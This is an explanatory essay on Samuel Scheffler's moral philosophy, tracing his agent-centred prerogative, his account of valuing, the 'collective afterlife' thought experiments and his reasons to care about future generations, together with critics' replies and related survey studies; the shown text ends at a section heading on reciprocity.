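# Samuel Scheffler's "Why Worry About Future Generations?" and the collective afterlife

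## 1982 to 2010: the permission to favour one's own projects, and what it is to value something

Philosophers who study the ethics of future generations ask why anyone should care about people who will be born after everyone now alive is dead. One common answer is that future lives will matter as much as present ones and there may be a great many of them, so people living now ought to help those lives go well. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues instead that people already have strong reasons to want humanity to survive and flourish after they die, and that most of these reasons come from what they love and value.

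Scheffler studied at Harvard and Princeton, taught at Berkeley from 1977 to 2008 and then moved to New York University, where he became a professor of philosophy and law. Three of his books matter most here. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he defended a person's freedom to pursue her own projects even when she could do more good by dropping them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked what people would lose if they knew that humanity was about to end, and in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he set out the reasons people have to care about those who come later. The 1982 book contains almost nothing about future generations, but in it Scheffler developed his objections to the idea that morality consists in making the world as good as possible, which often underlies appeals to future welfare.

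### Consequentialism and the ranking of outcomes

Consequentialism is the view that one must always bring about the best available outcome. It requires an impersonal ranking of outcomes from best to worst, meaning one that does not change with who is asking or whose life is at stake. Classical utilitarianism, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by the total satisfaction they contain, minus the dissatisfaction. Scheffler prefers a ranking in which a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

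Two related ideas, beneficence and population axiology, come up throughout the debate. Beneficence is concern to promote people's welfare as such, whoever they are. A consequentialist who ranks outcomes by welfare alone in effect makes beneficence the whole of morality. A population axiology ranks outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. We need one to judge whether ten billion good lives are better than five billion slightly better ones, or to compare a long human future with a short one on impersonal grounds. Scheffler set population questions aside in 1982. He held population constant for simplicity when explaining how a ranking might favour the worst off, and he listed questions of population among those his own preferred ranking does not settle.

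### The integrity objection

Bernard Williams had attacked utilitarianism in a 1973 book written with J. J. C. Smart. Utilitarianism makes a person as responsible for what she fails to prevent, including other people's actions, as for what she does herself. So she must abandon a project she has built her life around whenever other people's projects create a situation in which abandoning it does more good. Williams thought this severed a person's actions from her convictions, and he called it "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

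Scheffler thought the objection needed restating. If the complaint is that a person's projects become dispensable once things get bad enough, it counts against nearly every moral theory except egoism, since nearly all of them require people at some point to drop what they are doing and help. Consequentialism differs in requiring people to give time and energy to what they care about in strict proportion to the good this does. But people come to care about a friend, a craft or a cause without first calculating that good, and they go on caring far more than it would justify. In this form the objection applies whether the harm to be prevented comes from a flood or from other people's wickedness. It also applies to every consequentialist theory, including one that lists integrity among the goods to promote, because it is an objection to the rule of action, which a better ranking of outcomes would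 leave in place.

A consequentialist can reply that the theory only sets a standard for which acts are right. It does not require people to consult it, and if consulting it would damage their integrity, it may well imply that they shouldn't. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had already separated the standard of right action from the motives people should have. Scheffler discusses this reply at length and does not claim to refute it. He argues instead that the unease behind the objection has a sound basis whether or not consequentialism damages anyone's integrity. Each person has her own point of view, from which she cares about her projects because they are hers, and a moral theory may reasonably reflect this by allowing her some room to favour them.

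### The prerogative

Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative is a permission, within limits, to give one's own interests and projects more weight than an impersonal ranking gives them. It allows people to pursue their projects even when the outcome will be worse as a result. Consequentialists also advise people to look after themselves, but only when doing so does the most good. Mill and Sidgwick both observed that it often does, because people usually know their own needs best and can do the most about them.

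One crude design, a "protected zone", would require a person to produce the best outcomes for half of her time, say, and let her do anything she liked with the other half. Scheffler admits that the idea sounds ludicrous, but he explains what is wrong with it. It divides each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and nobody can live a life of integrity while alternating between the two. It also gives the egoist complete freedom. A man who tortures political prisoners for a living may act fully in line with his values, but his project still deserves no moral protection. A good prerogative therefore has to apply throughout a person's life and have limits.

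Scheffler's own proposal makes the limit depend on two quantities, the good a person could do and the sacrifice it would take. She may choose a less than best outcome provided that its shortfall, measured against each better outcome she could bring about, does not exceed by more than a certain proportion what that better outcome would cost her. He states this only in words, and the symbols that follow are an addition. Write V for an outcome's value in the impersonal ranking, M for the multiplier, and S(B, O) for what the agent gives up by choosing B instead of O. She may choose O if, for every available outcome B that ranks above it,

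V(B) − V(O) ≤ M × S(B, O).

If M is 10 and a sacrifice would cost the agent 3 units, she may decline to make it unless the gain exceeds 30 units. If M were zero, she would always have to bring about the best outcome, as consequentialism requires. She would never have to give up anything if M grew without limit.

The words "for every" matter more than they may seem to. Suppose that M is still 10 and that a woman wants to spend the afternoon practising the piano. She could instead make a phone call that gets some help to a stranded family, which would do 15 units of good for 1 unit of sacrifice, or drive out and fetch them herself, which would do 50 units of good for 6 units of sacrifice. The drive alone would not require her to leave the piano, since 50 is less than 10 times 6, but she must make the phone call, since 15 is more than 10 times 1. She may then stop there, because going on to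 the drive would add only 35 units of good for 5 more units of sacrifice, and 35 is less than 50. This is roughly what most people would expect of her.

In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), Shelly Kagan, who had commented on the book in draft, called the original wording garbled and put forward the multiplier M, which Scheffler later adopted. Their version compares the agent's loss with the net loss to other people, whereas the 1982 wording compares it with the overall difference between outcomes, which already includes her own loss. If the ranking adds gains and losses, a multiplier of 10 in the formula above is equivalent to 11 in theirs. The difference is not substantive, and Scheffler himself says that the appearance of mathematical precision is artificial.

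The prerogative never forbids anyone to do what is best. A person who gives up her own projects for the greater good does something admirable but not required, and a person whose project is to bring about the best outcome may pursue it. In a footnote, Scheffler leaves open how big M should be and whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. The formula sets no such limit, so for any sacrifice, some gain is large enough to require it. This becomes awkward when the possible gain includes the lives of everyone who might ever exist, as it does in the later dispute over longtermism (the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority).

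### Restrictions, and the rich uncle

Ordinary morality contains prohibitions as well as permissions. Most people believe that one must not kill an innocent person even to stop several others from committing equally bad killings. Scheffler calls rules of this kind agent-centred restrictions and finds them much harder to explain than the prerogative. In his test case, unless an agent harms one innocent person, five other agents will each inflict the same harm on a different innocent person, and the choice has no other morally important effects. Under a restriction, she must not harm the one. But if such harms are so objectionable, why is it wrong to reduce their number? Saying that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to prevent harm only restates the restriction without explaining it.

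His asymmetry thesis is that the prerogative has a principled rationale in the independence of each person's point of view, while restrictions have no comparable rationale. He does not deny that restrictions are intuitively attractive, and he is sympathetic to common-sense morality. He wanted to show that someone could consistently accept the prerogative without restrictions, a position he calls a hybrid theory, and so to press defenders of common-sense morality to explain why they accept restrictions as well.

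Kagan saw a serious difficulty in the hybrid. Most people think that nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M has to be large enough to let a person keep the money. But the formula depends only on the size of the losses, not on who causes them. Any M that lets a man keep his $10,000 while a stranger dies will apparently also let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. A restriction against harming would rule out the murder, but Scheffler had declined to include one.

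Scheffler replied in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", a 1992 essay that he revised for the 1994 edition of the book. He begins by denying that Kagan's two cases involve equal sacrifices. Giving up money one already has tends to hurt more than forgoing money one never had, and inheriting by murder brings horror, shame, the risk of prison and a damaged character. A normal nephew therefore sacrifices little by not killing. That leaves the nephew who has no qualms, and Scheffler concedes that the theory can seem to reward psychopathy. He answers that a lack of qualms does not make murder good for the murderer, and that a murderer without a conscience can still go to prison. That may be so, but the uncle's protection would then depend largely on how killing him would affect his nephew, which is an odd basis for protecting him.

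He adds that a general practice of killing for profit would be catastrophic in a way that a general practice of keeping one's money would not. But he recognises that the prerogative applies to one act at a time, and that no single murder has all those consequences. The argument from general practice might support a firm rule against harming for one's own ends, or only a rule of thumb.

The main change is a second version of the prerogative. The original "pure-cost" version considers only the sizes of the losses. The "no-harm" version still lets a person give her own interests extra weight, but she may not harm others in pursuit of ends that fall short of the best outcome. The nephew therefore may not harm his uncle merely to get his money. Harming someone to produce the best outcome remains permissible, so the theory still contains no agent-centred restriction. Scheffler accepts an odd consequence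 of the new clause. Suppose Edward has three options. The first is what he would most like to do, and it harms nobody but has the worst results. The second has somewhat better results but requires harming someone. The third has the best results but requires an extraordinary sacrifice from him. Edward may choose the first or the third, but not the second.

Scheffler had started with a no-harm version in his 1977 dissertation, but gave it up because he thought that any reason for it would also be a reason for full restrictions. By 1992 he no longer found that objection conclusive. Prohibitions on harming are easier to teach, absorb and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and they fit everyday ideas about who is responsible for what. These are reasons to exclude harming from permitted selfishness, but they do not show that harming is wrong when it prevents something worse. He thinks this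 argument has considerable force, but he insists only that there could be a reason for the no-harm version that is not also a reason for full restrictions. That is enough to show that a hybrid theory can forbid the uncle's murder without contradiction. The protection must then have a separate justification, because the rationale for the prerogative itself does not concern harm.

Kagan had a further complaint, which matters more for the question of future generations. People do not spend their lives promoting the general good, and Scheffler responds that they need not. Kagan asked why that should be the rational response. He suggested that commitments and close relationships might be valuable in a way that gives morality a positive reason to leave room for them. Scheffler does little to develop this idea in the 1982 book. He treats people's attachments as a fact that morality has to accommodate,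 and he explains what people are permitted to do about them. The prerogative permits a woman to spend her life restoring a forest that will mature a century after her death, or to take up the piano, but it gives her no reason to do either.

### Valuing

Scheffler came closer to that question in "Valuing", the essay that opens his collection *Equality and Tradition* (2010). He restated the account two years later in the lectures *The Afterlife* (2012). To value something, in his view, is to have a cluster of connected attitudes, and he names four:

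1. a belief that the thing is good, valuable or worthy;
2. a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances;
3. a disposition to experience those emotions as merited;
4. a disposition to treat certain facts about the thing as reasons for action when deciding what to do.

In *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Kubala (2017) illustrates the account with an opera lover. She believes that going to the opera is worthwhile. The finale of *Götterdämmerung* sends her into ecstasy, and she is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. She is not embarrassed by her tears in the third act. When she plans her week, she gives the opera some priority.

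Believing a thing valuable is only one part of valuing it. A person can sincerely judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and never feel moved to open one, without being irrational. As Kubala points out, people have limited time and feeling, but they can in principle judge the value of any number of things. This distinction between judging and valuing departs from consequentialism, on which everyone should bring about whichever outcome is judged better. On Scheffler's account, an opera lover sees reasons to buy a ticket that her neighbour does not see, even if they agree entirely about the merits of Wagner.

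The account describes an attitude, however. It implies that people who value a thing see reasons to act on its behalf, but they may not have those reasons, since their belief that the thing is valuable may be false. An argument that people have reasons to care about the future must also show that the reasons they see are ones they actually have.

Kubala accepts that one can believe a thing valuable without valuing it, but he thinks one can also value a thing without believing it valuable. His example is Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time but is in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and is frustrated when Spain score in the final. He finds these feelings perfectly appropriate, but would still say, if asked, that following football is not a worthy pursuit. A defender of Scheffler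 could answer that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament, which he does think worthwhile, or that he must believe in football's value without admitting it. Kubala replies that Rafael's emotions concern the matches and their results, and that the only evidence for a hidden belief is the feelings and motives it was supposed to accompany. The example is persuasive for guilty pleasures, but it is a weaker objection to Scheffler's view where people care about their children, their work or their country's institutions, because they usually do believe these are worth caring about.

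The emotional part of the account bears most obviously on the future. To value something is to be vulnerable to how it fares, and many of the things people value can fare well or badly after they die. Wills and bequests would make little sense otherwise. In the 2012 lectures, Scheffler asked how far people's confidence in what they value depends on others living on after them. He calls this survival of others the collective afterlife.

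## 2012 and 2013: what we would lose if humanity were about to end

Scheffler gave the lectures at Berkeley in March 2012. He published them the next year in *Death and the Afterlife*, with a third lecture, comments by the philosophers Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny, and his replies. He does not believe that anyone survives death, and he writes mainly about people who share that view. When he describes how "we" would react, he means himself and whoever else would react the same way.

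### The doomsday scenario

Scheffler asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. Your own life would be no shorter, so you could be indifferent to this if you cared only about your own experiences. He thinks hardly anyone would be. Dismay is itself an experience, and it could spoil people's remaining years, but that can't be all they would mind, because they would not be dismayed unless the destruction of the earth already mattered to them.

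He also expects that few people would try to work out whether the end of the earth was good on balance, though the answer is not obvious, since it would end torture and oppression as well as love and art. He infers that people care about more than getting the best consequences. This is weaker evidence, since people may assume that the good in human life outweighs the bad. Scheffler mentions this possibility in a footnote and does not find it very plausible, but he does not argue against it. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad* (2018), adds that a consequentialist can be dismayed even by the best outcome available, because it may still be bad.

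Much of the reaction would be grief for particular people, places, institutions and ways of life. Scheffler calls this the conservative dimension of valuing, meaning that to value something is, almost by definition, to want it to last. People normally deal with their deaths by leaving what they value to others, through wills, traditions and communities. They also take comfort in dying while friends and family are still alive, because they can think of the future as "a party one had to leave early". The asteroid would take away both ways of coping with death.

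Humanity's imminent end would also change what seemed worth doing in the meantime. Cancer research would seem less worthwhile, because a cure may be a long way off and its value lies in helping many people over a long time. The prospect of everyone else dying would discourage researchers, since it is pointless to pursue a goal that nobody can reach. Scheffler finds it surprising that they happily pursue goals they expect others to reach after they themselves are dead.

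### The infertility scenario and the afterlife conjecture

The asteroid would kill everyone's children and friends, and horror at their deaths might explain the whole reaction to it. Scheffler therefore turns to a case without early deaths, P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). No child has been born for more than twenty-five years, so humanity is dying out, though everyone can live a normal lifespan. People lose interest even in sex, and the government opens "national porn shops" to revive it. The narrator, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music and wine but rarely succeeds.

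Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is that people facing humanity's imminent end would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them, so every element of valuing would weaken. He thinks this most likely for projects with distant goals, creative work that needs an audience, and efforts to sustain a tradition or a community. He is less sure about reading a novel or eating an excellent meal. He suggests that people think of such pleasures as parts of a good life, and that they may tacitly think of a life as one link in a chain of generations. If that chain were about to end, the pleasures might not mean the same to them.

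Some things would still matter if humanity were about to end. People in severe pain would still want it to stop. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance and might gain some, although friends also need interests outside the friendship, and those might fade. The collective afterlife would still matter to people who knew there would be none, since otherwise its loss would not upset them. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never mattered outside the game, so approaching extinction cannot make it matter less. But if people play games partly for relief from things that really matter, games might lose their appeal once little seemed important.

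### Three dependency theses

The conjecture concerns people's attitudes, and it could be true even if those attitudes were mistaken. Scheffler therefore distinguishes three theses, each of which allows for the exceptions above:

- **Attitudinal:** if people lost confidence that others would live on after them, many things would matter less to them.
- **Evaluative:** those things are actually valuable only if others will in fact live on.
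- **Justificatory:** people are justified in attaching importance to those things only if others will in fact live on.

The conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. To connect it with the other theses, Scheffler imagines people who have lost heart because they believe humanity is about to end. An all-powerful being could restore humanity's future, and with it their justified belief in that future, or could give them a drug that made them believe in it falsely. Either would revive their enthusiasm. But he expects them to consider the drug a worse option, because after taking it they would be wrong to think that their activities mattered.

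If Scheffler is right, people tacitly accept the evaluative and justificatory theses, but those theses may still be false. He finds it hard to believe that cancer research would be as valuable as ever in an infertile world. He is less certain about a historian who loses interest in Bulgarian military history. The historian may be making a mistake, or he may have discovered that the value of his work always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

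### The limits of egoism and individualism

Everyone now alive will die before very long, yet world leaders do not treat this as a crisis, and most people do not conclude that their work is pointless. In the infertility scenario, the same people die at the same ages, but nobody comes after them, and people would see this as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival or that of the people they love.

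This could mean that people are more motivated to secure humanity's survival than their own, or that they depend on it more. Scheffler's arguments mainly support the claim about dependence. People can live lives full of things they value while knowing they will die, but they would find this much harder if they knew humanity was about to end. It does not follow that they will do much to prevent humanity from ending.

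He thinks that motivation would also favour humanity in some cases. If he could live longer only as the last human being, he would choose to die sooner and let humanity survive. He attributes this choice to the fact that almost nothing would matter in an empty world, rather than to altruism, and he would rather die along with everyone else than live on alone. He calls this dependence on others the limits of individualism, since even people with solitary interests rely on human society continuing. Kolodny suggested a harder choice, in which you live to old age among other people and humanity perishes when you do. Anyone who would still choose to die sooner so that humanity survives cannot be doing so to avoid loneliness.

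Wolf and Frankfurt objected to Scheffler's talk of limits to egoism. If people need successors to find their own lives worthwhile, they have a self-regarding reason to want them. Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book for Boston Review in 2014, added that this reason might extend only a few generations ahead, so a self-interested person could accept terrible global warming after that. Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" matters little, since people would still be vulnerable to the fate of strangers. That is fair, but people can be vulnerable in this way without being concerned for those strangers' welfare.

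Scheffler considers two simpler explanations of why extinction would seem so much worse than ordinary death. One is that extinction would upset people's expectations, since they grow up knowing that they will die but expecting humanity to continue. He answers that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. The other is self-interest, because the last generation would have nobody to feed or nurse them in old age. He does not believe that people would face extinction as calmly as they now face their own deaths, even if robots could look after them.

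These replies rest on Scheffler's sense of what is plausible, and the fiction gives them limited support. Hiller (2023) points out in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that people in James's novel hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them, and that this hoarding contributes to society's breakdown. In Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film of the book, the fighting continues even after a baby is born.

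In a note, Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons would console people if it appeared on earth just as human beings died out. He thinks it might, depending on what the species was like and how its history was related to ours. But he doubts that it would seem as good as human survival, partly because people would not feel the same personal connection to a future without humans. He also thinks people care about more than the survival of their values, since they want humanity to continue even though later generations will hold some values they would dislike.

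### Would people lose heart, and should they?

Wolf doubted the conjecture. She argued that people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their present lives and be motivated to live them well. They might recognise that they all shared the same fate, and feel a new solidarity with strangers. Frankfurt argued that people value music, friendship and creative work partly for their own sake, so a painter could find great satisfaction in a marvellous painting even if the world was about to end.

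Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies that a person can believe an activity is valuable and still lack the motivation to do it. He imagines Frankfurt stranded with a quill and scroll on an island that will sink into the sea soon after his death, and suspects that most people in that position would not write the response to Scheffler. But the island removes living readers as well as future ones, whereas an artist in an infertile world could have an audience for decades. Altshuler acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that artists need lasting approval to show that their work is more than a fad. That may be true of ambitious artists, but it does not apply to someone who sings in a choir as a hobby.

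Timmerman asks how people ought to react, which may differ from how they would. In his example, Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody will photograph it or discuss it afterwards. While working, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to find her work less worthwhile. Someone who thinks the sculpture is valuable partly because it carries on the tradition of sculpture will disagree, and Timmerman accepts that reasonable people may differ about this.

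Timmerman also argues that the end of humanity need not make most people's lives worse overall. Most jobs already serve people who exist now. A cancer researcher could turn to fighting global poverty, and might do enough good there to make her life at least as valuable as she had expected. People would also no longer need to save resources for later generations. Timmerman compares this to a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, but it burns down the night before their visit. They have a better holiday than they would have had otherwise, but they are right to be sorry about the museum.

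Timmerman thinks people would likewise be right to lament humanity's end, even if it left nobody worse off. The world would contain far less good than they had reason to expect, and many would lose something central to their plans, such as having children. The first reason is impartial, and he thinks people should also be sorry to learn that a black hole had prevented happy beings from ever evolving on a distant planet.

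He assumes in his argument that society stays orderly and that most people have many years left. Even then, he concedes, the supply of worthwhile projects would shrink as the population did. Every child saved from poverty would also grow up to be one of the last people on earth. Timmerman reports that Scheffler doubted people would take up equally meaningful projects. But that doubt is about what people would do, and despair could be widespread without being justified. Unjustified despair would support the attitudinal thesis but give no reason to accept the other two.

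### Alvy Singer and the Ponzi scheme

Humanity will die out eventually. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because the breakup is billions of years away. But if an imminent end would make many activities seem pointless, why doesn't a distant one?

Scheffler takes it as a fact that people are not troubled in this way. They seem to need humanity to survive for a long and indefinite time after them, but not for ever. He speculates that they do not know how to fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters, and he is not sure that they have a reason for their calm. But if people avoid despair only because they fail to imagine the timescale, someone who really understood it ought to side with Alvy. A better explanation of why cancer research still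 seems worthwhile is that a cure found today could help people for thousands of years before the end. That explanation is harder to extend to enjoying a meal.

Scheffler writes as if things can matter now only if humanity has a future. Johnston replies that if people's descendants were going to be docile food for hungry aliens, that would be as demoralising as having no descendants at all. So it seems that present lives can be worth living only if future lives are too. Since humanity will not last for ever, there will be a last generation. It will have no successors, so its members cannot live worthwhile lives. Then neither can their parents, or their grandparents, and so on back to the beginning, and no human life would ever have been worthwhile. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's return depends on new investors joining.

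He concludes that much of what makes life good does not depend on the future. People can enjoy food, conversation, music, games and friendship, and they can help others who are in distress now. His argument works against any theory on which a worthwhile life strictly requires worthwhile successors, but it does not rule out partial dependence. Suppose that each generation's lives contain 40 units of value that do not depend on the future, plus half the value of the next generation's lives. The last generation then has 40 units, the one before it 60, the one before that 70, and earlier generations approach 80. These invented figures show how an imminent end could halve the value of people's lives while an end a hundred generations away would make almost no difference, and so would give Alvy little reason to stop doing his homework.

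Scheffler could accept something like this, since he claims only that many things depend on the future and allows exceptions. But he would have to give up his boldest claim, that the idea of things mattering would be insecure if humanity had no future.

### Does the future matter more than our own survival?

A necessary condition for valuing things need not matter more than the things themselves. Johnston points out that nobody could value anything without the Big Bang, but that does not make the Big Bang more important than one's family. Scheffler had anticipated this objection by imagining a mineral that people must have in their diet to stay interested in life. A lack of the mineral would only cause people to lose interest, whereas they would see humanity's end as a reason to do so. They also care about humanity's survival in its own right. These differences answer the charge that Scheffler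 has confused causes with values, but they do not show how much humanity's survival matters compared with anything else.

Hiller argues that the infertility scenario cannot show this. Present people will die in both the actual world and the infertility scenario, and the difference is whether future generations follow them. The comparison leaves out a world in which present people live on indefinitely and have no successors.

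Hiller illustrates the mistake with a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110, having only one kind is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because the traveller dies. If the apples are lost first, that loss is 10 and the later loss of the oranges is 100, so the oranges may look ten times as valuable. But the apples would look ten times as valuable if the oranges had been lost first. In the same way, successors may seem so important only because people already know that they themselves will die. Hiller suspects that most people would prefer to live on indefinitely without successors.

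Altshuler makes a related objection. People choose their projects knowing that they will die, and many of those projects involve handing something on, so it is unsurprising that mortality does not undermine them. A fair comparison would involve people who had always been immortal and suddenly became mortal, and their projects might well collapse too.

These objections defeat the general claim that people value future generations more than themselves, but they do much less damage to the claim about dependence. Hiller thinks that if people care less about future generations than about themselves at the deepest level, they should not be very motivated to help them. But nobody alive today can choose to live indefinitely. Just as a traveller who has already lost the apples has every reason to look after the oranges, people who cannot secure their own survival still have every reason to help future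 generations.

### Evidence about how people react

Nobody has tested the afterlife conjecture directly. Scheffler warned that guesses about such unlikely circumstances are unreliable and impossible to verify. A few studies bear on parts of the conjecture.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked one group of British participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Another group considered catastrophes that leave 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, which is close to the infertility scenario. Participants said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23% (50 of 213) chose the difference between 80% and 100% when the catastrophe killed people, and 47% (97 of 208) did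 so when it sterilised them.

This fits Scheffler's view that early deaths distract people from the loss of the future. But more than half of the sterilisation group still thought the step to extinction was the smaller one. In an American sample, the figures were only 19% and 29%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants were also judging how bad an event would be, which a person could do without knowing whether she would still want to write her novel.

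Not everyone thinks human extinction would be bad. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 and 251 people in two American samples and 143 people in China. In each sample, 66% to 70% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, while 21% to 27% called it neither good nor bad. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons people endorsed most strongly, which is close to Scheffler's point about preserving what one values. The size of the neutral group suggests that indifference is more common than he assumed, at least when people answer a survey question.

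The nearest thing to a behavioural test is a study of an online game. In *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) studied 81,174 players during an eleven-week trial of the Korean game *ArcheAge*, after which the company deleted every character and possession. As the end approached, players largely stopped completing quests and improving their characters. But they sent more messages and formed more groups, and the mood of their chat became slightly more positive. There was no general breakdown of order, and only 334 players murdered another player's character in the last two weeks.

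This looks like what Scheffler predicted for long-term projects and friendship, but without the widespread despair he found plausible. However, the players lost their own characters along with the game world, so the study cannot separate the loss of a collective future from the loss of a personal one. They could also log off and go on with their lives.

Nearly a third of 1,409 American respondents expect the world to end in their lifetime, according to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* (2026), a summary of research led by the psychologist Matthew Billet. If they mean this literally, many people are carrying on with their lives under conditions much like Scheffler's scenarios. But Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that such beliefs can help people cope if they expect to play a part in the apocalypse and a utopia to follow. People with that hope do not believe that everything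 they value is about to disappear, and those who expect to survive death are not among the people whose attitudes Scheffler set out to describe.

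## 2016 to 2018: four reasons to care about future generations

Scheffler returned to the subject in the Uehiro Lectures, a series on practical ethics at Oxford. They appear online as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2015 Lectures*, but he gave them in early 2016. Wilkinson (2016) described the first one in *Not content with temporal parochialism* that January, the day after Scheffler delivered it. Scheffler published the lectures in 2018 as *Why Worry About Future Generations?*

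### Temporal parochialism

Scheffler thinks that people in modern liberal societies increasingly consider how their actions affect people on the other side of the planet, but feel more cut off from their ancestors and descendants. He calls this detachment from other generations temporal parochialism. Modern societies have few of the well-defined ideas that traditional societies had about how the living stood in relation to earlier and later generations. People still care about the future, as their passionate arguments about climate change show, but they have trouble explaining why the distant future matters to them.

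Climate change also threatens people alive today and children they will know. To set such relationships aside, Scheffler asks about people who will be born after everyone now alive has died. He calls them "future generations" rather than just "future people" because he has in mind a sequence that includes present people and in which each generation produces the next.

Most of the philosophers he criticises treat the question as one about moral duty. They look for a population axiology and hope to derive from it a principle of beneficence that tells people which outcomes to promote. Scheffler objects that such a principle could demand almost anything, because trillions of future people might outweigh everything that present people want for themselves. He also doubts that it would motivate anyone, because even if philosophers agreed on the best axiology, it would be unclear why people should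 care which outcomes it ranks higher.

Meijers and Wolters (2020) complain in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* that others had already discussed most of Scheffler's ideas in detail, and that he almost completely ignores earlier work on his central question, including David Heyd's *Genethics* (1992).

### Interest

Scheffler's reasons of interest come from the infertility scenario, in which people stop having children. If many activities would lose their value in that scenario, anyone who wants a life full of worthwhile activities has an interest in humanity's survival.

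Scheffler had already discussed distant goals and maintaining traditions in 2012. He also points to people's wish to belong to something larger than themselves. A philosopher, for example, wants to contribute to a discussion that will outlast her, and would not be satisfied as "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary". Thinking about the long term also helps people imagine how societies could be different.

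In *Review of Samuel Scheffler, Why worry about future generations?*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2019) doubts that Scheffler has found a distinctively non-utilitarian approach. She argues that his reasons could be prudential, meaning that they appeal to a person's own good. They could be descriptions of what people care about, which give nobody a reason to care. Or they could be moral, in which case utilitarians already accept them. Reasons of interest look prudential, and she finds it somewhat grotesque to give them much weight, because with so many future lives at stake, it would be odd to protect them in order to feel better about one's own daily life.

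Scheffler denies that future generations matter only because people have an interest in their survival. He says people have this interest partly because future generations already matter to them. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing to the other reasons for caring about the future.

Scheffler's denial that reasons of interest are prudential answers the charge of selfishness. A father whose daughter is ill has an interest in her recovery, since his own life will be much worse if she dies. But he has that interest because he loves her. The charge of redundancy is harder to answer, because the father has ample reason to look after his daughter regardless of how her death would affect his own life. Scheffler would do better to accept that some reasons of interest are prudential. A historian who cares little about humanity at large may still need successors for his work to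 be worth doing. It is not grotesque for him to have that reason, so long as he recognises others too.

Greaves also questions the premise. Given that there will be future people, the living may lead better lives by doing something for them. But Scheffler needs the stronger claim that lives go better when there will be future people than when there will be none, and this does not follow. Greaves adds that it may not be healthy to want so much to be needed.

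### Love of humanity

Scheffler concludes that many people love humanity, because they would grieve over its end even if it did not affect their own projects. Anyone who loves a person is distressed at the thought of her coming to harm, and many people are vulnerable in the same way to the fate of the human race. They seldom notice this because they take its survival for granted. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, points to Scheffler's quotation from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who confessed to a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for human life to continue and thought it would be a great shame if the adventure stopped.

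People may love only their own part of humanity. The political theorist Avner de-Shalit argued in 1995 that people care about later members of their communities because those members will carry on their ideas and values, and that this concern fades as the community changes. The infertility scenario cannot show that he is wrong, because it would end every community. Westerink (2020), in *Motivating future-oriented actions*, proposes another test, in which the world contains only two communities, sometimes rivals. A meteorite is about to destroy one of them, but its members can still warn the other to flee. Westerink expects most people to think that the doomed community has a reason to want its rivals to live. That seems right, but ordinary sympathy would also explain it, because the warning saves people from an early death. A cleaner test would let the rivals live to old age either way and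 vary only whether they could have children.

Wallace argues that people love humanity as a species with a history that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings, not merely as a biological kind. This love makes them care about future generations, but it doesn't give them reasons to be concerned directly about individual future people. Wallace notes that love of humanity and beneficence could give people different reasons if the social conditions that met most people's basic needs turned out to be bad for culture. Someone who loves humanity might then regret a future in which nearly everyone was comfortable, though beneficence would give her no reason to regret it.

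### Valuation

Much else that people value would disappear along with humanity, including Scheffler's examples of beautiful singing, graceful dancing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes. The practice of valuing anything would disappear too, and so he writes that "the future of humanity is the future of value". Reasons of valuation are reasons to prevent this loss. Unlike reasons of interest, they do not depend on a person's own activities, so someone who has never danced may still want there to be dancers in five hundred years.

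Crocker thinks these reasons concern culture more than human generations. Suppose that aliens kidnapped the residents of Kathmandu and raised their descendants to know nothing about life on earth. People might still love those descendants as fellow humans, but would no longer have reasons of interest, valuation or reciprocity to care about them. Suppose instead that aliens landed among the last ageing humans, learned everything they could from them and soon took up human debates, such as whether Hamlet was really mad. Humanity's end would still be sad, but less so than if its culture ended too. Crocker thinks artificial intelligence might also carry on human culture, though how much this would console people depends on whether they think it could be conscious.

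Scheffler had already granted that a successor species might be some comfort. But Crocker's examples suggest that two of his strongest reasons, interest and valuation, do not require human beings in particular. Scheffler has to rely mainly on love to explain why human survival matters beyond the survival of human culture.

### Reciprocity

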